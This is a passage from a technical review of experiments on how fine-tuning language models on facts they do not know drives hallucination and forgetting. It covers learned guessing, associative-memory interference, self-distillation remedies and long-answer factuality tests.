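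Every answer in the self-aligning data was wrong, yet models fine-tuned on it also outscored those fine-tuned on the incompatible data, by 5.25, 9.78 and 6.97 points on the three kinds of test. They scored higher in 45 of 48 comparisons. A filter for correctness would have rejected every self-aligning answer and accepted every incompatible one.

This doesn't mean that false answers are good training data, because the two sets had the same questions but different kinds of explanations. The base model wrote the explanations for its own wrong answers, while those for the correct answers came from GPT-3.5 or, in medicine, from the source of the questions. Some of the advantage may come from the base model's explanations being easier to imitate. Ren and colleagues also found that a blend of incompatible and self-aligning data most often did best, so complete agreement with the base model was usually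 not ideal.

"Incompatible" is also a stronger condition than SliCK's "unknown". The researchers kept a question only if the base model had more than 50% confidence in its own answer, so in the incompatible set, training had to overturn the model's confidence in a specific wrong option. For the Benedict question, in contrast, the model had many weak guesses. The experiment shows that training against a model's existing answers is harmful, which may be a different problem from training on facts it lacks.

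In another test, which is closer to the theory, they gave each question in the incompatible data a short passage containing the knowledge needed to answer it. Average accuracy rose from 32.5% to 40.7% for Llama 2 7B, from 36.4% to 45.8% for Llama 2 13B and from 37.9% to 41.9% for Mistral, although the test questions had no such passages. The imitation argument predicts this kind of improvement, because the student now has the knowledge that the demonstrator had.

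### What a student answers when it doesn't know

The experiments so far only count right and wrong answers. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied which wrong answer a student gives, again with Llama 2 7B. They hypothesize that a student learns a single "blind guess" for all the training questions it can't connect with anything it knows, and gives that guess when asked another such question.

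The blind guess is the distribution over answers, P, that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples if the student ignores what each question says:

P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, and sᵢ is the target answer for example i. In SFT, P_unf is the frequency of each answer among those examples. This is the policy averaging from the theoretical argument, for a student that cannot distinguish between unfamiliar questions.

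The first test used MMLU questions with the options A to D. The researchers called a question unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct option a low probability, and they made half of the training examples unfamiliar. In the training data for one fine-tuned model, each letter was the correct answer equally often. For another model, the answers to familiar questions were also spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models tended to choose the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread across the four letters, and the second model's towards half B and half C.

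Only the answers to unfamiliar examples differed, so those answers must have caused the difference in guessing. The second model still chose A or D on familiar questions, so it had not just learned that B and C were common.

A second test used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and called it unfamiliar if more than 6 were wrong. They then trained three students:

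| Targets in training | Behavior on unfamiliar test questions |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answers throughout | More and more wrong answers |
| Correct answers to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" targets, but not matched to unfamiliar questions | "I don't know" about as often as on familiar ones |

The last student shows that the training data must pair "I don't know" with the questions the student can't answer. It isn't enough for the demonstrator to abstain on other questions.

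Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in reinforcement learning. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. When "I don't know" also scored −3, guessing was the better choice, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. It answered "I don't know" to those questions when that response scored 0.

This is the most direct evidence that students learn how to respond to questions they can't answer. It concerns hallucination in the broad sense, which includes questions where the student never had a good answer. It doesn't explain why the student trained on Unknown pairs began to fail on HighlyKnown questions, because a student that could perfectly tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones could learn a blind guess for the unfamiliar ones and keep all its other answers. The researchers also note that their account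 covers wholly unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar.

### Later models and the limits of short answers

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model and caution that results may vary with others. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024), researchers found an effect in the same direction when they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 2,500 known facts, on 2,500 unknown facts and on a mixture. Known facts gave the best results and unknown facts the worst, with a gap of 5.1 to 5.5 points on each of three measures. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) builds on the work with PaLM 2-S and with little-known facts, and studies how the effect of fine-tuning interacts with the user's later prompt.

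Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, applied SliCK to Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B and trained both on MaybeKnown facts only, so they did not vary the share of Unknown facts. Many other facts became easier for the models to produce, including about 31% of the WeaklyKnown facts for Qwen2 and 43% for Llama 3. But about 21% of the HighlyKnown facts for Qwen2 and 14% for Llama 3 dropped to a lower category. Some facts change category whenever the test is repeated, because the prompts and samples are random, though the researchers attribute a significant part of the changes to training. The results support the view that MaybeKnown facts are useful, but suggest that training on even these can weaken the model's recall of facts it knew well.

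All of these models are small or old by current standards. A larger model should already know more of the facts in the same dataset, but it isn't clear whether each fact it doesn't know would do as much harm. In the experiments of Ren and colleagues, the gap between harmonious and incompatible data was smallest for the 70B model, at 5.5 to 9.4 points depending on the test, but it was larger for the 13B model than for the 7B one.

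Short answers make these experiments possible because a program can check a name against a reference, and a given test can classify each question-answer pair as known or unknown. But the format leaves out much of what matters in ordinary use. A student that can only reply with a name cannot hedge or give just the part of the answer it is sure of. A long answer may also contain one unknown claim among twenty known ones, and we can learn little about that case from a training set made up entirely of Unknown pairs.

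Early stopping may also be harder to use in practice. In these experiments, all the training data was for one task, and a development set of similar questions showed when to stop. Developers usually fine-tune on many tasks at once, and Gekhman and colleagues point out that the best time to stop may differ between tasks. By the time a model has trained enough on one task, it could already have fitted many of the unknown facts in another.

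## Experiments on the cause: learned guessing or damaged memory

A habit of guessing doesn't obviously explain why the students of Gekhman and colleagues began to fail on HighlyKnown questions. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compare three explanations, which make different predictions:

- Learned guessing: every training target is a definite answer, so the student learns to answer regardless of what it knows. The harm should then be about the same whatever the new facts are about.
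- Limited capacity: a model can store only so many facts, so new ones displace old ones when the store is nearly full. The harm should then grow with the number of new facts and affect stored facts of every kind.
- Interference: a model represents similar subjects in similar ways, so a change made for a new subject also changes its answers about subjects that resemble it. The harm should then fall mainly on facts about similar subjects.

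More than one of these could be true at once.

### Accuracy falls as the student learns new facts

Kaplan and colleagues first reproduced the earlier finding on three newer models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They fine-tuned the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown pairs and 8,000 Unknown pairs covering four relations from EntityQuestions, such as the country a place is in and the language of a written work. They then tested the fine-tuned models on other HighlyKnown questions about the same relations.

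In the smallest model, accuracy on these held-out questions rose to 93% in the first epoch or two, while the student learned the format. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the student learned the Unknown facts, and stopped falling once the student had learned them. A student trained on the HighlyKnown pairs alone ended at 96%. The two larger models ended at 85–86% when trained with the Unknown pairs, 11 to 12 points lower than without them.

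Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less well. On held-out MaybeKnown questions, it fell from about 64% to 43% in the smallest model and by 18 to 19 points in the larger ones. The pattern reversed on WeaklyKnown questions, where the student trained only on HighlyKnown pairs dropped from about 16% to below 5%, while the one also trained on Unknown pairs stayed at about 14%. Leaving out unknown facts therefore protected most of what the model knew, but not the facts it could barely recall.

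All three explanations predict that adding Unknown pairs does harm, so Kaplan and colleagues needed a different experiment to tell them apart.

### Invented places and random identifiers

The experiments used invented places, each assigned a real country at random. Some names combined pieces of real place names, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question was always which country the place is in. The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million, and the student always learned all of them.

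Accuracy on held-out known facts fell by 39 points from its peak with a million name-like places. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every size.

The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the base model's internal representation of each name and its representations of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They then trained a student on 10,000 facts of each kind.

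| Invented name | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on known facts (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The kind of answer mattered much less than how the places were named. In another test with a million facts, the researchers replaced the real countries in the answers with invented country names or random labels. Whichever kind of answer they used, the loss was 38 to 41 points when the places had name-like identifiers and about 4 points when they had random ones.

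This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the capacity explanation, since a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned a million new facts and lost at most 4 points. Kaplan and colleagues also treat it as evidence against learned guessing, because both student models were trained to give definite answers to the same number of questions whose answers they could not have known, but only one forgot much.

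### How learning about Bergadena can change an answer about Milan

To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues model the student's store of facts as an associative memory. Each subject x has a vector k_x, called its key, and each possible answer y has a vector u_y. The memory is a single matrix W, the sum of one product for every stored fact:

W = Σₓ u_f(x) k_xᵀ

where f(x) is the stored answer for x. To answer a question about Milan, the model multiplies W by Milan's key and compares the result with each answer vector. The score for answer y is

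s_y(Milan) = u_yᵀ W k_Milan = Σₓ ⟨u_y, u_f(x)⟩ · ⟨k_x, k_Milan⟩

The angle brackets denote inner products, which measure how far two vectors point the same way. If all keys were at right angles to each other, only the fact about Milan would contribute. In practice keys overlap, so facts about other cities also contribute a little. The model answers correctly as long as Italy has the highest score.

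Now the student trains on "Bergadena is in Greece". One training step with learning rate η adds

ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ

Here ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. The step therefore moves the answer for Bergadena towards Greece and away from what the model would have said. Because the change is to the shared matrix, it also alters the score of each answer y for Milan, by

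η ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ · ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

The first factor depends only on the answers, and the second depends only on how much the two keys overlap. Training on "Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece" can push the model just as strongly towards "Greece", but if the key for Loc_fcfb46ee overlaps little with Milan's, the answer about Milan hardly changes.

As an invented example, suppose the student scores Italy 2 points above Greece for Milan, and training on a new place raises Greece relative to Italy by 3 points for that place. If the new place's overlap with Milan is 0.7, Greece also gains 2.1 points for Milan, and the student now answers "Greece". If the overlap is 0.1, Greece gains 0.3 points and the student still answers "Italy".

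With many new places in many countries, the pushes partly cancel. What remains behaves like a random sum, and the chance of forgetting a fact depends on

m / (η √(S/d))

The student is more likely to forget the fact when this ratio is smaller. Here m is the correct answer's lead before fine-tuning, d is the number of dimensions, and S is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the stored subject. Forgetting should therefore rise with both the number of new facts and their similarity to old ones. The student should forget facts with a small lead first, which fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown questions.

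The model assumes that keys stay fixed during fine-tuning, but Kaplan and colleagues found that they move. In the first epoch, the representations of held-out places drifted by about 5% (measured as one minus cosine similarity) in every condition. The drift stopped there with random identifiers but reached 11% with name-like places. The model also assumes that no two new facts share an answer, which is false when the answers for a million places are all countries. Because of these simplifications, Kaplan and colleagues use the model only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much more.

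Even that works only if overlap means something narrower than the similarity in the table. An average similarity of 0.45 over a million random identifiers makes S at least 200,000, whereas S can't exceed 10,000 for 10,000 places, whatever their names. The formula would therefore predict more forgetting from the million identifiers, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the 10,000 name-like places. Perhaps much of the 0.45 comes from a harmless component that all inputs share. The formula does put the four kinds of name in the right order when the number of facts is the same.

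### Limiting what fine-tuning changes

If new facts damage old ones through the student's output scores, then holding those scores steady should reduce the damage. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with self-distillation. They trained the student for one epoch on HighlyKnown pairs only and froze a copy of it as a teacher. They then trained the student on all the pairs with the loss

L = L_SFT + λ · L_distill

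where L_distill measures how far the student's probabilities for each token have moved from the teacher's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over tokens), and λ was 1. This teacher has no information that the student lacks. Its only role is to keep the student close to how it behaved before it met the unknown facts.

The table compares this method with alternatives on the smallest model, in percent.

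| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Penalty on changes to all weights | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| Penalty on changes to weights judged important | 94.8 | 82.6 |
| Small added matrices only (LoRA) | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Attention weights only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward weights only | 94.1 | 78.2 |

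Self-distillation lost about 2 points from the 93% peak, compared with 15 points for standard SFT, and the student still learned nearly all the new facts. In the two larger models, it prevented about 80% of the forgetting.

The associative-memory model may explain why penalties on the weights helped less. The size of the update for Bergadena doesn't depend on Milan's key, so a penalty on that size is the same whether or not the update changes the answer about Milan. A stronger penalty on important weights raised accuracy on known facts to 86.9%, but the student then learned only 44.4% of the new ones.

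A further test with 10,000 name-like places supports this explanation. When the researchers applied the distillation loss only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens, the student lost about 3 points. With 76 random tokens, it lost about 10 points, as much as under standard SFT. Keeping the student's ranking of plausible answers was apparently enough to prevent most of the drop.

Training only the attention weights also protected known facts, but for a different reason. Researchers think that the feed-forward networks, which sit between the attention layers, hold many of the model's facts. With these networks frozen, the student learned the question format but almost none of the new facts. It was trained on the same 8,000 definite answers to questions it couldn't answer, and still got 93.1% of the held-out questions right. So training on such answers did little harm to known facts unless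 the student also memorized the answers. However, freezing weights might also have kept the student from learning a guessing habit. Kaplan and colleagues report that for the larger models, training all the attention weights was not restrictive enough, and they had to limit training to one attention matrix.

They then tried both methods on ordinary instruction data, fine-tuning the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. Another model extracted facts from the examples and turned them into questions, and the researchers kept 229 that the base model knew well for testing. The best accuracy in any of the three runs was 86.9%. Standard SFT ended 7.4 points below that, self-distillation 1.7 points and attention-only training 0.9 points. A larger model also judged the models' answers to 200 instructions. Counting wins and ties, the self-distilled model did about as well as the standard one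 (52.3% against 50.5%), and the attention-only model did somewhat worse, at 47.2%.

These differences amount to only about 17, 4 and 2 questions. The 86.9% peak came from the standard SFT run, partway through training, and that run ended only 2.6 points below where it began. The other two runs ended at their own highest accuracy, so neither showed any overall forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues did not train a model on Alpaca with its unknown facts removed, so this test shows that the two methods help on realistic data but not that unknown facts caused the decline.

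### What random identifiers can't rule out

The comparison between Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee tests a crude form of learned guessing, in which the student becomes equally careless about every question. Kang and colleagues had found that students guessed more selectively, giving a learned guess to unfamiliar questions and correct answers to familiar ones. A student trained on random identifiers might learn to guess only for strings that start with "Loc_", which would leave its answers about real cities unchanged.

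Names like Bergadena have no such marker. A student trained on a million of them might learn that a place name doesn't indicate the country, and start to disregard what it has stored about Milan. This habit should carry over more readily to similar names, so the harm would increase with similarity, as interference also predicts. The graded result therefore fits both explanations. Self-distillation doesn't distinguish them either, since it would limit both a new habit and damage to stored facts.

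The wrong answers could help distinguish the two causes. If interference is the cause, a student that gets Milan wrong should tend to name the countries of the invented places whose keys are closest to Milan's. If the student has learned to guess, its errors should instead follow the overall frequency of countries in the training data, like the blind guesses that Kang and colleagues observed.

Kaplan and colleagues measure hallucination only in the narrow sense, so their held-out questions don't test whether a student has become more likely to invent a country for a town it never knew. Self-distillation might not reduce that tendency at all, because its teacher has already been trained to give a definite answer to every question.

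*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) examines this other kind of error, in which models make up answers to questions outside their knowledge instead of expressing uncertainty. The models did this after SFT on trivia-style questions. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could still separate the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. The models still had the information they needed to abstain but had stopped acting on it. A learned habit of answering explains this result, while interference among stored facts does not.

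### Guessing and forgetting in a small model

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed both problems in small models that they trained from scratch. The models had 44 million parameters by default and learned from biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. A model that knows nothing about a person can do no better than predict each birthplace at its overall frequency, as the ideal imitator in the theoretical argument does. The models reached that level of performance early and stayed there for a while before they started to learn about individuals.

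As soon as the models learned facts about people in the training data, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in it. These predictions were worse than ones based on overall frequencies. The models were still less confident about unseen people than about those they had seen, so some signal of unfamiliarity remained. No SFT had taken place, so a tendency to guess can arise in pre-training, along with the knowledge.

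The researchers then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped only partly. Fine-tuning on people who were rare in the original data did not cause this collapse, and it raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse. Zucchet and colleagues also reproduced the main effects in a tiny network without attention, which had learned to match 8,192 random keys to 30 possible answers. They conclude that the damage was mostly in the feed-forward memory. This fits the finding that training only the feed-forward weights causes as much forgetting as standard SFT.

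The timing of the forgetting fits less well with the results of Kaplan and colleagues. In their study, forgetting happened while the new facts were being learned, but in the other study it happened before. The associative-memory model is consistent with early forgetting, because the term u_Greece − ū is largest when the model gives a wrong answer high probability, which makes the first updates the largest. Kaplan and colleagues also trained their student models on an equal number of known facts, which may have reduced the effect of the first few updates.

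Random keys harmed the tiny network, while random identifiers did very little harm in Qwen. The network's keys had only 64 dimensions, so two random keys would typically overlap by about 0.12, positively or negatively, and these small overlaps add up over thousands of facts. In such a crowded memory, interference is hard to distinguish from limited capacity. The million harmless identifiers show that Qwen had spare capacity, which may not be true of every model.

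### How the harm reaches other kinds of question

Gekhman and colleagues found losses of up to 6 points on relations that were absent from training. Interference between similar subjects doesn't easily explain these losses. Kaplan and colleagues tested held-out facts from the relations they trained on, and their invented facts were all about where places are located.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suggest that shared wording is one way that fine-tuning on unknown facts leads to hallucinations. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, major and university. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on the biographies of 2,000 of them, so they knew which facts the model had seen. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those 2,000 and kept the other half for testing. In some versions, they replaced all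 the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as the major, with questions about people the model had never seen.

Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the test people. It fell less on real questions from Wikidata, and least on the other three attributes, probably because the training data still contained known examples of those attributes.

Including known examples of the same question type greatly reduced the damage from unknown ones. When the training questions about majors covered both known and unknown people, accuracy declined slowly until the unknown people dominated. When the researchers removed the questions about known people, even a small number about unknown people did severe damage. This result makes more sense if the student model learns how to treat each type of question. If it can't answer any of the training questions about majors from memory, it would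 learn to rely less on memory for that type. If the harm came only from new facts overwriting old ones, a few new facts should do little harm.

Measurements of attention support this reading. Students trained on unknown facts paid less attention to the person's name in the question, as Ghosal and colleagues had found for obscure subjects, and accuracy fell along with attention. Adding a penalty for changes in the output of the attention layers reduced the harm on the affected attribute and on the Wikidata questions. But attention to the name dropped further on the Wikidata questions even as accuracy improved, so lost attention to the name can't be the whole mechanism. Zucchet and colleagues also found that attention stayed stable, which counts against lost attention as a general explanation. They introduced new people in the same biography format as the old ones, whereas Dang and colleagues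 moved from biographies to questions, which may be why attention shifted only in the second study.

Dang and colleagues wanted to find out what makes the harm spread from one task to another. They trained the student on a reasoning task with unknown people and wrote four variants that differed from the original in wording, meaning or both.

| Variant of the trained task | Share of words in common | Drop in performance (%) |
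| --- | --- | --- |
| The task itself | 1.00 | 25.6 |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.8 |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.6 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.7 |
| Different wording, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.9 |

Wording mattered far more than meaning. This could plausibly explain the losses across relations, because questions like "Where was … born?" and "Where is … located?" share a form but ask for different facts. Dang and colleagues confirmed their main question-answering results on EntityQuestions, but tested the role of wording only on the invented biographies.

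The result also complicates the claim of Kaplan and colleagues that "semantic" overlap drives forgetting. Bergadena resembles Bergamo in the model's representations, but the two names also share pieces of text. A test with invented city names that share no pieces with real ones would help show whether the similar representations or the shared text matters.

A model that learns a new fact can also start using that fact's answer in unrelated contexts. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) added texts to a model's training one at a time, each ending in one of twelve keywords. After training on a text that claimed people associate joy with the color vermilion, the model said that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion", and gave similar answers about sand and skin. The researchers call this priming. They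 measure it by how many times more probable the keyword becomes after prompts that share its theme, such as color, but are unrelated to the inserted text.

Across 1,320 texts, the best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the keyword before training. Texts whose keyword had a probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, and the rest caused very little. This pattern appeared after only three presentations and held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Surprise is a cause of priming as well as a predictor, because when the researchers rewrote the texts that caused the most priming to lead up to the keyword more gradually, making it less surprising, priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other two.

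An answer with a low probability before training is close to an unknown one, so priming is a second way for unknown facts to produce errors. But it can't account for most of the harm across relations, because priming was much weaker when the theme changed, for example from colors to countries. The mechanism is also unclear. In PaLM 2, the more a keyword's probability rose in its original context, the more the keyword spread to other contexts. Gemma and Llama did not show this link, and Sun and colleagues write that the mechanism "still eludes us".

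### Lost facts and hidden facts

A student that no longer says Milan is in Italy may have lost the fact or may only have stopped retrieving it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that apparent forgetting is often a retrieval failure, because early training steps on a new task disrupt the link between stored knowledge and the old task. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, can restore abilities that seemed lost. Accuracy at a single point in training therefore can't show whether the knowledge is gone.

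Dang and colleagues provide evidence that much of the student's knowledge survives fine-tuning on unknown facts. They fine-tuned students on unknown facts and added known facts, amounting to 20% of the data, at the end of training. Accuracy on questions about the test people came close to that of a student trained only on known facts, although the added examples did not include those people. Mixing the same examples in throughout training worked less well. Known facts about some attributes also improved accuracy on attributes they did not cover. The student could not have relearned the test facts from the added examples, so it must have retained many of the facts it had been getting wrong.

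Kaplan and colleagues also write that interference may disrupt recall without erasing the knowledge. The associative-memory model is also consistent with this. In the example, the memory still contains the entry that links Milan to Italy, but the link to Greece is now stronger.

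## Experiments with long answers and real instruction data

The written answers that developers usually fine-tune assistants on tend to mix claims the model knows with claims it doesn't. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, measured this in Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They split 3,467 answers into atomic claims and found an average of 18.5 per answer, about 11.5 of which required knowledge. They then asked a base model, Qwen 3 4B, several questions about each claim that required knowledge. Judging by its answers, the model did not know 21% of these claims, or between two and three per answer. Dropping every answer with an unknown claim would leave only about a third of the data.

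Truth also has to be checked claim by claim. Usually, a language model splits the student's answer into atomic claims, a search tool retrieves evidence for each one, and another model judges whether the evidence supports it. FActScore is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, averaged over all answers. A student can raise this score by saying less, because a two-sentence biography with only safe claims gets 100%. The number of claims a student made and how often it refused to answer therefore help in interpreting its score.

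These experiments repeatedly use two tests. One asks for biographies of people who have a Wikipedia page. The other, WildHalu, asks about real subjects from fields such as computing, finance and geography. About half of these subjects have no Wikipedia page.

### More niche facts, fewer true claims

In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) varied how many niche facts a student saw. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for three epochs on 10% to 100% of LFRQA, a set of 14,016 questions with human-written answers full of details that most writers would have to look up. Some students also trained on LIMA, about 1,000 prompts with answers that its makers selected or wrote to be especially helpful. LIMA's answers are much longer, averaging 44 claims, compared with fewer than 9 in LFRQA, but only 171 of its prompts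 simply ask for information.

The table gives the percentage of claims that the fact-checking procedure found true.

| Share of LFRQA used | Biographies, without LIMA | Biographies, with LIMA | WildHalu, without LIMA | WildHalu, with LIMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 44.4 | – | 77.4 |
| 10% | 56.5 | 51.0 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| 40% | 53.4 | 47.5 | 79.0 | 73.9 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 44.3 | 75.3 | 73.7 |
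| 100% | 50.2 | 46.8 | 73.8 | 73.0 |

Truthfulness fell as the amount of LFRQA grew from 10% to 100%, though on biographies it recovered slightly at the end. Adding LIMA lowered it further in every row, by 0.7 to 5.9 points. However, the student trained on LIMA alone did worse on both tests than the one trained on LIMA and 10% of LFRQA, possibly because LFRQA's short answers taught the second student to write less.

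Using a larger share of LFRQA also means more training steps, which could have caused the decline by themselves. To check this, Wu and colleagues made a second version of the data by removing the quarter of claims about which the base model was most uncertain and having GPT-4o join the rest into new answers. With this version, truthfulness rose as the amount of data grew, so the extra training alone did not cause the decline.

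Removing the uncertain claims also made the students less helpful, as judged by GPT-4o. It compared each student's answers with those of the student trained on LIMA alone and was told to ignore correctness. Wu and colleagues report a p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for both the gain in truthfulness and the loss in helpfulness. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives this value when 16 comparisons all go the same way. The comparisons share a base model and much of their training data, so they are weaker evidence than 16 independent ones would be.

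The trade-off may be partly due to length. Training on answers with a quarter of their claims removed teaches the student to give less detail, which leaves fewer chances for error but also less for a judge to like. The experiment had no control that removed the same number of claims at random, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from shorter answers. Niche facts alone also did not make the students more helpful. Without LIMA, the helpfulness score on biographies fell from 22.1 to 15.6 as LFRQA grew from 10% to 100%, on a scale where the student trained on LIMA alone scores 50.

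### A better-informed copy of the same model

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B write two sets of biographies, changing only whether it was given reference material. For each of 495 people, it wrote ten biographies from memory and another ten with passages from Wikipedia in its prompt. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on each set and asked both copies for biographies of 183 other people, without any passages.

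| Model | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model, with Wikipedia passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Student trained on biographies written from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Student trained on biographies written with passages | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |

The student trained on the more accurate biographies was less accurate. This is close to a direct test of the imitation argument, because the demonstrator and the student are the same model and the passages supply the information the student lacks. Both students gave almost the same number of correct facts, but the one trained on the more accurate biographies gave about two more wrong ones, which looks more like extra guessing than lost knowledge.

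The gap between the students is only 2.2 points, and Lin and colleagues report no significance test for it. The gap was much larger when they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a student to favor one answer over another. They used the passage-based biographies as the preferred answers and those written from memory as the rejected ones. The student's FActScore fell to 23.5, and it stated 34.9 wrong facts per biography. A developer who rated the biographies for accuracy would usually have preferred the passage-based ones too.

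They also tested real instruction data, using the larger Llama 2 70B and 3,200 prompts from Open Assistant. One student trained on the human answers, and another trained on answers the base model wrote after seeing five similar examples.

| Model | FActScore on biographies | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, shown five sample biographies | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Student trained on human answers | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
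| Student trained on the base model's own answers | 48.5 | 19.6 | 20.6 |

Compared with the base model, the student trained on human answers gave about 6 more correct facts per biography and 13 more wrong ones. It had learned to make more claims but had not forgotten what it knew about people in general.

Training on the base model's own answers also raised FActScore on a set of factual instructions, from 38.6 to 42.0. On a third test, the student trained on human answers scored higher, with 54.4 against 53.3. On general instructions, GPT-4 slightly preferred that student's replies. The human answers differ from the model's own in length and wording as well as in facts, so unknown facts may not have caused the whole gap. The benefit may also depend on the model, since Becker and colleagues found no gain when they repeated the method with Qwen 3 4B.

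### Changing only the share of known claims

Becker and colleagues therefore tried to hold everything else constant. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on three versions of the same Open Assistant data, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The base model knew all of the claims that required knowledge in one version, half of them in another, and none in the third. All three versions kept the claims that required no knowledge. The table shows the results for 500 biographies.

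| Known claims in training | Claims per training answer | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

On WildHalu, the FActScores were 86.1, 80.4 and 79.5.

#### How much of the gain comes from refusals

The researchers count a refusal as a fully supported answer, so the 214 refusals contribute about 43 of the 69.9 points. Counting only the biographies the students wrote, the average scores would be about 47, 37 and 38, and the student trained only on known claims would lead by about 10 points instead of 31.

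Even those 10 points may overstate the difference. A student that refuses to write about obscure people is scored only on better-known ones, about whom it makes fewer mistakes. In a related comparison, Becker and colleagues found that such a student refused almost exclusively on subjects about which a normally trained student made false claims. Those refusals are desirable, but they mean that the two students' averages cover different people.

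Comparing totals avoids this problem. The student trained only on known claims made far fewer claims than the 50% student, and most of the claims it left out were false. It stated 37% fewer true claims and roughly 62% fewer false ones (about 2,500 instead of 6,500).

The number of refusals in training strongly affects the results. In a larger version of the data, with all 3,165 rewritten answers and the unknown claims removed, a student trained with 302 refusals refused 252 biographies and had a FActScore of 76.4. When the researchers kept only 100 of the refusals, the student refused 66 biographies and scored 49.7. A student trained on the original human answers scored 34.1, so nearly two-thirds of the gain over that student depended on the other 202 refusals.

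#### Why half known looks like none known

The 50% student scored almost the same as the 0% student. If harm rose steadily with the share of unknown claims, it should have scored about halfway between the 0% and 100% students. The two scores may be so close because the researchers kept as many claims from each answer as they could while meeting the target share. For an answer with eight known claims and three unknown ones, the 100% version keeps the eight known claims, the 0% version keeps the three unknown ones, and the 50% version keeps all three unknown claims plus three of the known ones.

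Wherever known claims outnumber unknown ones, the 50% and 0% versions contain the same unknown claims, so going from 0% to 50% only adds known claims. The 50% student made more true claims in total, but the share of its claims that were true hardly changed.

This differs from the short-answer experiments, in which known examples offset some of the damage from unknown ones. There, the known and unknown facts were in separate training pairs, whereas here they were in the same answers. An answer that moves from familiar facts to unfamiliar ones may still teach a student to keep going when its knowledge runs out.

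The refusals fit this explanation. All three students were trained on the same 302 refusals, which came from prompts where too little known content remained for an answer. For the 100% student, lacking the knowledge was a reliable sign that it should refuse. It was not reliable for the other two, because they were also trained on many answers that stated things they didn't know. This matches what Kang and colleagues found with mismatched "I don't know" targets on trivia questions.

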